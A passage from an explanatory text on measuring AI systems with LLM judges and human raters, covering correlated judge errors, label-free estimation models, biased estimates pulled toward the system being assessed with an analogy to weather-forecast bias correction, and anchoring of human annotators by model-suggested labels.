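The error tables need a lot of data when the scale has many levels. A five-point scale gives each grader 25 cells, and many of them stay nearly empty in a small evaluation. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) replaces the table with five numbers per judge, one for how sharply the judge's scores rise with quality and four thresholds for how the judge uses the scale. On 1,600 news summaries scored by five LLM judges, AGORA and Dawid-Skene matched human ratings about equally well (rank correlations of 0.556 and 0.555). On random subsets of 50 summaries, AGORA averaged 0.550, while Dawid-Skene fell to 0.529, about the same as a plain average of the judges' scores. AGORA still assumes that judges' errors are independent given the quality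 of the answer.

### What shared mistakes do to the estimates

Suppose B and C learned from similar material and tend to accept the same wrong answers. Their accuracies stay at 80 and 70 percent, but they are now wrong together on 13.5 percent of answers instead of 6, and their scaled agreement rises from 0.24 to 0.54. The formula then gives estimated accuracies of 77 percent for A, 95 for B and 80 for C. A is the best grader but gets the lowest estimate because it doesn't share the mistakes of the other two.

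In this case, the correlation between B's and C's errors is 0.41. Much less is enough to change the order:

| Error correlation | A (truly 90%) | B (truly 80%) | C (truly 70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| 0.2 between B and C only | 82% | 88% | 75% |
| 0.41 between B and C only | 77% | 95% | 80% |
| 0.2 between every pair | 90% | 86% | 77% |

If correlation is spread evenly, it keeps the order here but makes the weaker graders look better than they are.

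The wrong accuracy estimates also make the method's verdicts less accurate. With A, B and C estimated at 77, 95 and 80 percent, B outweighs A and C together, so the method repeats B's verdict on every answer and is right 80 percent of the time. A majority vote would have been right 84 percent of the time, and A alone 90 percent.

Three graders aren't enough to detect shared mistakes, because the model can fit their three agreements perfectly whether or not their errors are independent. A fourth grader, D, allows a check using three products of scaled agreements: A–B times C–D, A–C times B–D, and A–D times B–C. The products are all equal if the graders' errors are independent. If only B and C share mistakes, the third product differs from the other two.

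An error common to all the graders can escape this check. Imagine four judges who each lean towards a popular answer, matching it independently 90 percent of the time, and suppose the popular answer is itself right 90 percent of the time. The judges are right on 82 percent of answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Every pair agrees on 82 percent too, a scaled agreement of 0.64, so all the checks come out perfectly and the formula gives each judge an accuracy of 90 percent. That figure measures how well they match the popular answer. The correlation between any two judges' errors is 0.39, almost exactly the average that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found among real LLM judges. (If the popular answer is also what the system being assessed tends to write, the estimate is pulled towards that system.)

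### How often LLMs repeat each other's mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a Stanford benchmark collection, and 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 33 percent of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, which mostly had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

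Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers accounted for developer and architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes grow more similar as models become more capable, using a different measure that adjusts for accuracy and uses the probabilities that models assign to each option.

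Later results in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) support the same conclusion. Models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent, although for 98.4 percent of the questions at least one model gave the correct answer.

Two judges that both give a wrong pass/fail verdict always agree, so it matters how often LLM judges are wrong on the same items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* measured this for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 preference pairs from RewardBench. Each was right on 91 to 93 percent of the pairs, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56 (95 percent interval 0.42 to 0.68), and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. The correlation among five much weaker open-weight judges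 was 0.20. The frontier judges each made so few errors that the 0.56 estimate is uncertain, but even the bottom of its interval is as high as the correlation that put A last in the example.

Some of this correlation could come from difficulty, since hard items are hard for everyone. Dawid and Skene's assumption would still fail in that case, because it requires ratings to be independent given the true class alone. However, adjusting for difficulty, as measured by the open-weight judges' errors, barely changed the correlation between frontier judges on RewardBench (0.465 before and 0.467 after).

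Evidence is mixed on whether picking judges from different developers helps. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data in online shops, compared 21 judge configurations and found an error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the difference was only 0.05, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different developers. Mixing strong and weak judges may help more. On RewardBench, the correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight one averaged 0.07. This supports the assumption that graders err independently, but an agreement-based estimate needs at least three graders, so at least two would come from the same tier and still share errors.

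*Nine Judges* also tried Dawid-Skene on its panel. Three of the datasets test whether a model can judge how statements relate to each other, with the majority of 100 human annotators as the reference. These are the percentages of correct verdicts:

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0 | 70.7 | 71.8 |
| SNLI | 77.7 | 77.6 | 84.2 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7 | 89.5 | 91.2 |
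| RewardBench | 92.7 | 92.7 | 95.5 |

Dawid-Skene helped slightly on one dataset and did harm on another. The last column shows how much accuracy the panel lost compared with the best judge, which can't be identified without labels. Weighting the votes by each judge's measured accuracy did not recover that loss either, reaching only 72.2 percent on MNLI.

The assumption that judges err independently fails most visibly when they all agree. If nine judges of this quality were independent, their unanimous verdicts on MNLI would be wrong about 0.02 percent of the time, but the actual rate was 9.1 percent. Some of those "errors" may be defensible readings, since people disagree about many of these items. But the judges' mistakes remained strongly correlated even where at least 80 percent of the annotators agreed.

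Models fitted without labels are still useful for choosing which verdicts a person should check. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, fit a related model and compute a risk score for each majority verdict. The score depends on how uncertain the panel is, how far each judge departs from what the others predict, and how much the verdict changes with the answer order or the rubric. On Chatbot Arena, the majority of 17 judges was wrong on 34 percent of items. In the half with the lowest risk scores, it was still wrong on 19.5 percent, compared with 22.2 percent in the half with the lowest uncertainty under Dawid-Skene. Ba and colleagues describe the hidden quantity in their model as the panel's consensus rather than the truth.

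### Asking one judge ten times

An evaluator with a single LLM judge might ask it about each answer ten times and treat the verdicts as if they came from ten graders. Zhang and Martinez (2025) tested this in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, using 52,500 verdicts from seven open-weight models on whether responses to reasoning questions reached the right answer.

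Judges that grade the same answers repeatedly tend to pass some incorrect answers every time and others never. If the verdicts were independent given the truth, a judge that wrongly passes 30 percent of incorrect answers would pass each one about three times in ten. On the main set of 150 items, the correlation between two verdicts on the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across models and prompts, so ten verdicts carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

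The standard version of the model uses a binomial distribution for the number of passes, which assumes that the verdicts are independent. Under that assumption, an answer that passes ten times out of ten is almost certainly correct, so the model gives the judge a very low error rate. In all 42 combinations of model, prompt and item set, this version underestimated the total error rate (the false pass rate plus the false fail rate), typically by 0.31. None of its 95 percent intervals for the false pass rate contained the value computed from human labels.

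Zhang and Martinez replace the binomial with a beta-binomial distribution. Each answer gets its own probability of passing, which varies around one average for correct answers and another for incorrect ones. One extra parameter, ρ, measures how strongly verdicts on the same answer are correlated. At ρ = 0 the model reduces to the binomial one. At ρ = 1 all ten verdicts on an answer are identical, so the data contain nothing beyond the pass rate and the error rates cannot be identified. For ρ between 0 and 1, three verdicts per answer suffice if ρ is known. If ρ is unknown, four verdicts can leave two solutions, and five identify the parameters in almost every case.

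On the main item set, the new model's 95 percent intervals contained the true false-pass rate in 90 percent of the combinations, partly because they were very wide, averaging 0.53 for a rate between 0 and 1. The point estimates also remain doubtful when ρ is high. In simulations with ten verdicts per answer and a true total error rate of 0.25, the estimate was 0.016 too low at ρ = 0.5 and 0.187 too low at ρ = 0.9. With the benchmark's standard prompt, six of the seven judges had a ρ above 0.7, where the correction removes only part of the bias.

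The method also fails for a judge that is no better than chance. On harder questions without a reference answer, all seven judge models passed incorrect answers at least as often as correct ones. The fitted model assumes that judges pass correct answers more often, so it ranked the answers worse than chance.

### A range instead of a number

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) drops the independence assumption and shows that, without labels, the verdicts then establish nothing about the share of items in a class, such as the share of toxic responses. Any pattern of verdicts could come from judges whose flags are unrelated to toxicity, in which case the true share could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Assuming that toxic responses get at least as many flags as harmless ones does not help, because both could still get equally many.

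Minimum values for a judge's sensitivity and specificity, taken from labelled data, do narrow the range:

lowest share = (flag rate + minimum specificity − 1) / minimum specificity

highest share = flag rate / minimum sensitivity

The share of toxic responses is highest if every flag is right and the judge's sensitivity is at its minimum. It is lowest if the judge misses no toxic responses and its specificity is at its minimum.

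In their example, experts had found 65 percent of 1,000 responses toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2 percent, with a sensitivity of 0.795 and a specificity of 0.871. The formulas put the share of toxic responses between 49.7 and 70.7 percent. Replacing the measured rates with cautious lower limits, to allow for sampling error, widens the range to between 46.8 and 74.4 percent. Adding verdicts from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 did not narrow the range, even when the calculation accounted for which judges agreed on which responses.

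The Rogan-Gladen correction treats the same two rates as exact and returns a single figure, 65 percent. The range requires only that the judge do no worse on new data than it did on the labelled sample. Averaging the labels on the 1,000 labelled responses already gives 65 percent with a margin of error of 3 points, so the wide range becomes useful when the evaluator moves on to responses that nobody has labelled.

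If the records show only how many judges flagged each response, and not which ones, the first range widens to between 34.8 and 73.1 percent. For another 28,194 responses, only the counts were available, and the range was 55.4 to 100 percent.

### What a few human labels contribute

An evaluator can use even a handful of labels to work out which class is which, which removes the label-swapping ambiguity. Zhang and Martinez revealed the true labels of 10 percent of the items in each of their 42 combinations. The average error in the estimated share of correct answers fell from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points where the judge did better than chance, and from 27.3 to 4.0 where it did not. These gains are too optimistic, because the labelled items contained correct and incorrect answers in nearly the same proportions as the whole set, which a random sample of 10 or 15 items often would not.

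The labels did not help to classify individual answers, so an evaluator who needs reliable verdicts on them needs a better judge. For judges only slightly better than chance, labelling 5 percent of the items made the ranking of the rest worse, and six of 15 fits ranked them in reverse order. With so few labels, the model sometimes counted a pass from the judge as evidence against an answer.

Larger labelled samples can supply the error rates directly. *Joint Item Response Models for Manual and Automatic Scores* (Bengs, Brefeld and colleagues, 2025) does this for school tests in which software scores written answers. Its model has two layers. The first gives the probability that a human scorer would accept an answer, based on the student's ability and the question. The second gives the probability that the software reproduces the human score, estimated from answers that both have scored. Once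 these rates are known, a student's ability can be estimated from the software's scores alone. The pass-rate equation behind the Rogan-Gladen correction gives the probability that the software accepts an answer, with the probability of human acceptance in place of the system's accuracy.

If the software has a sensitivity of 0.9, it rejects 10 percent of the answers a human would accept. A rejection by the software therefore lowers the estimate of a strong student's ability less than a rejection by a human would. Accounting for these errors made the ability estimates more accurate in simulations and on eight reading questions from the 2012 PISA study.

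A second version of the model lets the software's error rates depend on ability. This possibility also matters for AI systems, since Fiedler found that one judge's sensitivity and specificity differed between two systems. To fit this version, Bengs and colleagues first estimate the abilities and question parameters from the human scores alone, then hold these fixed while estimating the software's errors. This prevents the software's scores from shifting the scale used to measure its errors, but any bias in the human scores remains in the result.

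Labels can also show which errors the judges share and whether a more complicated voting rule is worth using. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* used 100 human-labelled examples from each of eight factuality datasets to choose between a plain majority vote, a 75 percent majority and two rules that discount judges with shared errors, and it chose the plain majority every time.

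## When the bias estimate is pulled toward the system being assessed

An evaluator with few reference labels can look for other evidence of how good the answers are. One cheap kind is a prediction, such as the system's stated confidence in its answers, the score of its previous version, or the scores a related model gives it. But combining a prediction like this with human ratings in a joint model can make accurate raters look biased. The problem arises when four things are true:

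1. Nobody knows the raters' biases, so the model estimates them from the ratings it is supposed to correct.
2. The model also contains a prediction of quality that comes from the system being assessed or from a related one.
3. When the ratings are lower than the prediction, the prediction may be too high or the raters may be too severe, and the ratings fit both explanations.
4. The model lets rater bias take any value, but counts any departure from the prediction as a worse fit.

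The best fit then attributes most of the gap to rater bias, and the estimated quality moves toward the prediction. This is the statistical form of anchoring on the system. Unlike human anchoring, it can happen even if the raters never saw the prediction.

### An example with a true quality of 60

Suppose a system's answers deserve 60 points on average, but a prediction derived from the system is 80. One independent check, such as a small expert review, gives 60, and so does the average of many unbiased raters.

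A joint model weights each source by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. Let a precision of 1 stand for a standard deviation of 10 points. The prediction has a precision of 4 (a standard deviation of 5 points), the check has 1, and the average rating has 100 (a standard deviation of 1 point). The model looks for the quality q and the rater bias b that minimise

4(q − 80)² + (q − 60)² + 100(q + b − 60)²

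The last term is zero whenever b = 60 − q, and such a b exists for every q. The ratings therefore rule out no value of q, although they are by far the most precise source. The other two terms determine the quality:

q = (4 × 80 + 1 × 60)/5 = 76

The estimated rater bias is 60 − 76 = −16, so the raters appear 16 points too severe although they are exactly right. The 95 percent interval for the quality runs from about 67 to 85 and excludes the true value. More ratings would not change any of these numbers. A standard significance test would not reveal the problem, because the prediction and the check differ by only 1.8 standard deviations.

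The evaluator can restrict the rater bias with a prior, an assumption about its likely size. A prior centred on zero with a precision of 1 adds the term b² to the sum. The estimated quality is then about 73.4, still much too high. A narrower prior helps more:

| Assumed standard deviation of rater bias | Estimated quality | Estimated rater bias |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 76.0 | −16.0 |
| 10 points | 73.4 | −13.2 |
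| 5 points | 69.0 | −8.7 |
| 2 points | 63.2 | −2.6 |
| 0 (raters assumed unbiased) | 60.8 | 0 |

But a narrow prior on rater bias pulls the quality estimate toward the raters' scores even if the raters really are severe. Suppose the true quality is 80, the prediction and the check are both 80, and the raters average 60. The model correctly gives 80 when rater bias has no limit, but 64 when the prior on that bias has a standard deviation of 2 points. The evaluator therefore needs outside evidence about how biased the raters are likely to be, such as their earlier scores for answers with reference labels.

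Independent checks help regardless of which source is wrong. In the original example with unrestricted rater bias, four checks instead of one would lower the estimate from 76 to 70, and 16 checks would lower it to 64.

### Variational bias correction

Weather forecasters face the same problem and have derived formulas for it. A forecasting centre regularly combines its latest short-range forecast with new observations. The result, called the analysis, is its best estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and the starting point for the next forecast. Many of the most useful observations come from satellites, whose readings are often biased.

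Many centres use variational bias correction, which estimates the satellites' biases and the state of the atmosphere together. The method minimises a sum much like the one above (Francis, Fowler and colleagues, 2023, *The effective use of anchor observations in variational bias correction*). The forecast corresponds to the system's prediction, the satellites to the raters, and trusted "anchor observations" to the independent check. Anchor observations include weather balloon readings and measurements of how the atmosphere bends navigation signals.

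The sum also contains a prior on the satellites' biases, centred on the previous estimate instead of on zero. This slows the drift toward a biased forecast but does not stop it. If the evaluator in the grading example did the same, starting from the 73.4 in the table and collecting new data with the same averages, the second estimate would be 75.5. Further rounds would bring it to 76, the same estimate as with no prior.

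After the Met Office, Britain's weather service, introduced the method, error in one-day forecasts of a standard upper-air measure fell by 7.1 percent in the northern hemisphere and 5.9 percent in the southern, according to slides by Eyre (2017), *The effect of NWP model bias on radiance bias correction schemes*. But the errors were measured against analyses, which contain part of the forecast's bias, so the comparison could miss a bias that the forecasts and analyses share.

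Variational bias correction assumes that the forecast model is unbiased. But forecast models have systematic errors, and the method can wrongly attribute them to the satellites.

### Eyre's one-variable model

Eyre (2016), in *Observation bias correction schemes in data assimilation systems*, calculated how much of the model's bias ends up in the forecasts. The atmosphere in this calculation is a single number, such as one temperature, and the symbols are:

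- M is the bias of the forecast model's own climate, the state the model drifts toward without observations.
- F is the bias of the short-range forecast, which meteorologists call the background.
- A is the bias of the analysis.
- w1 is the weight of the trusted observations in the analysis, and w2 is the weight of the satellites. The forecast has the remaining weight, 1 − w1 − w2.
- g measures how fast the model drifts. If each forecast closes a share a of the distance to the model's own climate, then g = a/(1 − a).

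The forecast starts from the analysis and drifts toward the model's climate, so F = (1 − a)A + aM. Once the biases have settled, this is the same as

A = (1 + g)F − gM

A centre can correct the satellites against the forecast by subtracting their average difference from it. The corrected satellites then have the forecast's bias F. With unbiased trusted observations, the bias of the analysis is

A = (1 − w1 − w2)F + w2F = (1 − w1)F

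Combining the two equations gives the share of the model's bias that remains in the forecast:

F/M = g/(g + w1)

Variational bias correction corrects the satellites against the analysis, so they have the bias A instead of F. The bias of the analysis is then A = (1 − w1 − w2)F + w2A, and the share becomes

F/M = g(1 − w2)/(g(1 − w2) + w1)

Eyre chose g = 0.1 and w1 = w2 = 0.2 to represent the Met Office's global system. The forecast then keeps 0.33 of the model's bias under the first method and 0.29 under the second, while the analysis keeps 0.27 and 0.21. In the slides, Eyre describes these values as larger than expected.

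The satellites' weight w2 does not appear in the first formula, so satellites corrected against the forecast reduce its bias no more than discarding them would, as long as the trusted observations keep the same weight. The joint method reduces it slightly more. But if the satellites were unbiased and the centre left them uncorrected, the forecast would keep 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2), or 0.20, of the model's bias. Correcting accurate instruments therefore raises that share from 0.20 to 0.29, just as correcting accurate raters raised the quality estimate in the grading example.

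The trusted observations have the largest effect. This table keeps g at 0.1 and the combined weight of the observations at 0.4:

| Weight of trusted observations | Weight of satellites | Share of model bias, corrected against forecast | Share of model bias, corrected jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
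| 0 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |

Without trusted observations, the forecast takes on the model's entire bias under either method. The corrected satellite data then agree with the forecast on average, so comparing the two would not reveal the bias.

If the forecast model has no bias, M is zero and both methods work perfectly. Eyre also expects the shares to vary considerably across a real forecasting system, depending on how many observations there are and how many are trusted.

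### What makes a trusted observation useful

Francis and colleagues extended Eyre's analysis to many variables and to observations with random errors. They found that some of the forecast's bias remains in the satellite correction even with trusted observations at every location, unless those observations have no random error. To remove most of the bias, the trusted observations have to be more precise than the forecast.

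*The importance of the timing of anchor observations* (Fowler, Francis and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the size of the effect for a single variable. With the paper's reference error variances, one update without trusted observations moves 20 percent of the forecast's bias into the satellite correction. A trusted observation as precise as the forecast reduces this to 12.5 percent, and one with a quarter of the forecast's error variance reduces it to 5.9 percent.

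The error from one update carries over into the next. In a simulated atmosphere with 40 variables, Francis and colleagues found that the bias in the satellite correction grew for about 90 cycles before it levelled off. An evaluator who tested such a method for only a few rounds would underestimate the final error.

Trusted observations also have to cover the places where the forecast is biased. Francis and colleagues tested this in a simulated atmosphere, with satellite observations at even-numbered points and trusted observations at odd-numbered points. When the forecast was biased only at the satellites' points, the trusted observations could not fix the satellite bias correction. When it was biased at both sets of points, they helped, provided the method assumed strong correlations between forecast errors at neighbouring points.

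The same correlations made the bias estimate worse when the forecast was biased only where the trusted observations were. The method then also adjusted the forecast where the satellites observed, although it had been right there, and attributed the resulting difference to satellite bias.

A biased forecast model drifts further from the truth over time, so Fowler and colleagues compared three schedules for the observations within the period that a single update covers. The satellite correction was most accurate when the trusted observations came at the end and the satellite readings halfway through. It was least accurate when the trusted observations came first, because observations made then could not capture the drift that built up afterwards.

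In one simulation with this worst schedule, the satellites' true bias was 0.5 and the trusted observations were less precise than the satellites. By the third cycle, the average error in the estimated bias had passed −0.5, so the correction was pushing the satellite readings further from the truth. (Fowler and colleagues had made the model's bias very large to bring out the effect.)

More precise trusted observations are not always better. On the worst schedule, they make the satellite correction respond more strongly to the satellite readings, and so to the later drift. On the best schedule, they improve the satellite correction but can worsen the estimate of the state at the start of the period. If the trusted observations are biased, giving them more weight increases the resulting error.

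Trusted observations are also easy to undervalue. Fowler and colleagues compared a popular measure of how much each type of observation improves a forecast with the effect of removing half the observations of that type. Removing trusted observations always did more damage than removing satellite observations, yet the popular measure sometimes rated the satellite observations as more valuable. The loss of trusted observations also looked less serious when forecasts were judged against the system's own analysis instead of the truth.

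### Finding out which source is biased

The average gap between observations and forecast equals the observations' bias minus the forecast's bias, so the gap alone is not enough to determine either bias. Dick Dee of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) stresses in two papers that separating the two requires other evidence.

The pattern of the gap between observations and forecasts can help show which of them is biased. In *Detection and correction of model bias during data assimilation*, Dee describes a satellite channel whose average gap from the forecast moved by 5 to 7 degrees over the year. The forecast model was known to have large seasonal temperature errors at that height, and other instruments confirmed that the satellite channel was accurate. Dee also suspects the model when several independent observing systems show a similar gap that the model's known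 faults could explain.

A centre that attributes the bias to the model can correct the forecast instead of the observations. Dee reports that correcting forecasts of atmospheric moisture halved the bias at six hours, which is good evidence that the model was the source. If the forecasts had become worse, the observations would have been a more likely source. But this method makes the opposite assumption, that any remaining bias in the observations is small, and it fails when that is false.

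A wrong correction can also create a trend that looks real. Dee's other paper, *Bias and data assimilation*, describes such an error in ERA-40, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. A mistaken correction to one satellite's readings produced a jump of about 1 degree in part of the temperature record for 1975 and 1976. Dee concludes that making no correction may be the safest option if the source of a bias is uncertain.

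Estimating both biases together still requires trusted observations. Fowler and colleagues cite early simulation results in which these observations remained necessary and worked best late in the period. Francis's thesis, *Bias correction of satellite data in data assimilation for numerical weather prediction* (2023), calls them crucial here because they provide the frame of reference for both estimates. *Observational bias correction in data assimilation* (Bormann, Hersbach and Dee, 2023), an ECMWF training course, lists interaction with model bias as one limitation of variational bias correction and adding further constraints as one way to address such limitations.

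### What carries over to grading

The meteorological papers are about forecasting, so applying them to AI evaluation is an analogy. The algebra applies to any joint model with the same terms, but Eyre's shares of 0.33 and 0.29 do not, because they depend on values chosen for the Met Office.

The obvious objection is that many grading methods contain no prediction from the system being assessed. The basic Rasch model estimates quality from ratings alone, and so did the study of micro1's interview agent. Without a prediction, there is nothing to pull the estimate toward the system in this way. The Rogan-Gladen correction and prediction-powered inference do use an automated judge, which may be related to the system, but they treat the human labels as correct and so have no adjustable human bias to absorb the gap. (If people produced the labels after seeing the system's answers, the labels themselves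 may be biased toward it.)

The risk is real for at least three kinds of method.

An evaluator tracking a system over time might use last month's estimate as this month's prediction while letting the raters' severity change freely. Suppose an update lowers the system's true quality from 80 to 60. With the precisions from the earlier example and one new check each month, the estimates for the next three months are 76, 72.8 and 70.2. After ten months, the estimate is still about 2 points too high. With no checks, the estimate stays at 80 and the raters appear to have become 20 points stricter. Having them rescore a fixed reference set would help test whether their severity had changed.

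When the estimate is pulled toward the previous score, any error in that score fades as new checks come in. A related model's prediction, however, may be too high every month, just as a biased forecast model keeps drifting toward its own climate. The estimate would then stay at 76 as long as the prediction was 80 and the weights didn't change.

**Mixing human raters with related judges.** Even without an explicit prediction, a joint model can pull the bias estimate toward the system if it includes LLM judges that resemble the system. Suppose nine such judges each give the system 80 because of a shared self-preference, and one human rater gives it 60. If the analyst sets the average severity to zero, as is common in Rasch models, and all ten graders count equally, the estimated quality is (9 × 80 + 60)/10 = 78. The human then appears 18 points too severe, and each judge only 2 points too lenient.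 Anchoring the scale to human ratings, as Sachdeva and Boudol did for hateful comments, avoids this result but keeps any bias the human raters have.

In each case, an evaluator can refit the model without the prediction or the related judges. In the first example, this changes the estimate from 76 to 60 and widens the 95 percent interval to roughly 40 to 80. The wide interval accurately reflects what a single check can establish when nobody knows how biased the raters are. If the two fits differ this much, the conclusion depends on the prediction, and the evaluator needs more independent labels before correcting the raters.

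The conditions on trusted observations suggest labeling the kinds of answers on which the raters and the prediction disagree, and including answers from the version being assessed. If a prediction is accurate for simple arithmetic but too high for medical advice, labels for arithmetic answers will not show whether the raters of medical answers are biased. Labels from before an update may not reveal a loss of quality after it.

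An evaluator can also estimate the raters' severity from other systems' answers that have reference labels, then keep that estimate fixed when scoring the new system. The new system's prediction then cannot change it. Like a shared calibration of an LLM judge, this assumes that the raters' bias carries over to the new system, so some of the new system's answers need labels too.

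## Human raters who see the system's answer first

New human labels are an independent check on a system only if the people who make them have not already seen its answers. Many labelling projects save effort by having a model propose a label and asking a person to confirm or correct it. The reviewer then starts from the proposed label, rather than from the item alone, and needs a reason to change it, so plausible errors tend to survive. This effect, which psychologists call anchoring, occurs in the reviewer's own judgment, before any joint model adds the statistical pull described in the previous section.

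Suppose a model labels 70 of 100 items correctly, and reviewers confirm those 70 labels along with half of the 30 wrong ones. The model then matches 85 of the reviewed labels, so an evaluator who treats them as the truth will credit it with 85 percent accuracy instead of 70. In general:

credited accuracy = true accuracy + (1 − true accuracy) × share of errors accepted

Weaker models gain more. At the same acceptance rate, a model that is right 40 percent of the time gets credit for 70 percent.

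The reviewers' labels understate the accuracy of a rival model whose answers they never saw. If the labels are yes or no, and the rival is also right 70 percent of the time but its errors are unrelated to the system's, it matches only 64 percent of the reviewed labels. Two equally good models then appear to be 21 points apart. A calibration sample built from such labels would introduce the same error into every score it is used to correct.

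### Crowdworkers and experts with suggested labels

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured the effect in a pre-registered experiment with 410 crowdworkers and over 7,000 annotations. The workers labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations. One dataset, from New York, covered Covid and vaccination and had 20 possible labels. The other, from Boston, covered local issues and had 41. Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts per dataset, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

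A control group saw no model's labels. Three other groups saw GPT-4's labels for the New York excerpts. One saw them as a list under the text, one saw the same list with a note that it came from an AI, and one saw them as highlighted options in the answer form. Schroeder and colleagues repeated the plain list with labels from Llama 3.1 70B and with GPT-4's labels for the Boston excerpts.

They scored the models with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are also in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's labels that the model found). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and 1 is perfect. These are the New York results:

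| | Blind | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-4's labels that at least three of five workers applied | 40% | 81 to 87% |
| Share that all five workers applied | 8% | 28 to 38% |
| GPT-4's mean F1 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama's mean F1 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4's F1 on "health education and support" | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Excerpts labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |
| Seconds per excerpt, GPT-4's suggestions | 54 | 66 to 79 |

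The F1 scores in the last column use reference labels from workers who had seen the list produced by the model being scored. The largest gain on any label was 0.56, for "health education and support". Judging by the first row, workers who saw the suggestions accepted roughly 70 to 80 percent of the GPT-4 labels that the blind workers had left out.

Suggestions did not make people faster, although Schroeder and colleagues had predicted they would. The assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions, which may explain the extra time. The assisted workers on the New York excerpts reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the blind workers did, so these checks would not have revealed the anchoring. Agreement between raters would not have revealed it either, because agreement rises when everyone sees the same suggestion.

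Showing raters one model's answers may also inflate other models' scores. GPT-4's and Llama's labels matched each other better (a mean F1 of 0.62) than either matched the blind workers' labels, so a reference that people made by reviewing GPT-4's suggestions would probably inflate Llama's score as well.

These were crowdworkers doing a subjective task on which even blind raters often disagreed. Experts may resist suggestions better, but the four policy experts in *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) also moved toward GPT-4's suggestions when assigning topics to paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one document blind and another with the suggestions, so every document was labelled both ways. The experts' average kappa with GPT-4 was 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them. GPT-4's precision rose from 44 to 71 percent and its recall from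 58 to 80 percent, which raised its F1 from about 0.50 to 0.75.

Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts more than doubled their average speed, from 96 to 225 words a minute. That average covers only three people, one of whom went from 110 to just 130.

In an earlier stage, the experts drew up the list of topics. Two who started from GPT-4's list ended with 12 topics, mostly by grouping or deleting its suggestions, while two who started without one ended with 27. The final list had 20 topics, and five, including policing and surveillance, had no counterpart in GPT-4's list. Reviewers may therefore miss topics the model left out, even if they correct the ones it proposes.

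### Suggestions that people reject, and suggestions that help

People do reject suggestions that look wrong to them. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021), 21 students labelled tweets as supporting, opposing or commenting on Covid measures, or as unrelated to them. Seven students saw no suggestions. The other 14 saw suggestions from a small language model trained on 200 expert-labelled tweets, and for seven of them the model also learned from their labels as they worked. On 60 tweets with expert labels, the group without suggestions was right 71 percent of the time and the two assisted groups 91 and 83 percent.

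This is weaker evidence that suggestions help than it appears, because the 60 test tweets were among the 200 that the model had learned from. As a result, 97 and 94 percent of its suggestions on them matched the experts' labels, and students who accepted every suggestion would have scored higher than both assisted groups.

The corrections are more informative. The model was right about 68 percent of the time on tweets it had not been trained on. Students who saw its fixed version accepted about 72 percent of its suggestions, and this share did not grow as they got used to it. They changed "comment" to "unrelated" 99 times and rejected 101 suggestions of "support" as neutral or unrelated. Some of the mistakes were easy to spot, such as one on a tweet about the fashion model Naomi Campbell travelling in a protective suit.

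However, the new tweets had no expert labels, so we can't tell from the number of corrections how many errors the students missed. Beck and colleagues also removed one assisted student who had accepted nearly every suggested label in less than a second per tweet. A project that didn't check for this would have kept that student's labels.

Suggestions can also correct human omissions. In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) revised a set of labels at Duolingo, a language-learning company that matches short sentences to fictional speakers. Against the revised labels, the original annotators' precision was above 0.9 on eight of nine labels, but their recall was often only about 0.5. An LLM caught some of the sentences they had missed, such as the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which belonged under "vegetarian". The annotators overlooked less than a recall of 0.5 suggests,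 because the guidelines had changed in the meantime and the sample deliberately favoured sentences on which the LLM and the old labels disagreed. In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025), a study of detailed annotation of meaning, suggestions also improved coverage but not speed.

### Separating repairs from accepted errors

Some changes toward the model's answer correct raters' mistakes, so the size of the shift doesn't measure how much harm the suggestions did. For example, blind raters and the model might agree on 70 of 100 yes-or-no items, all correctly. Of the other 30, the model is right on 12 that the raters got wrong, and wrong on 18. Its true accuracy is 82 percent, but it scores only 70 percent against the blind labels.

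Suppose the raters see the model's labels and adopt them in 20 of the 30 disagreements. The model scores 90 percent against the new labels, whichever 20 they are. If the changes include all 12 that correct a rater's mistake, the share of correct labels rises from 88 to 92 percent. If they include all 18 of the model's errors and only two corrections, the share falls to 72 percent.

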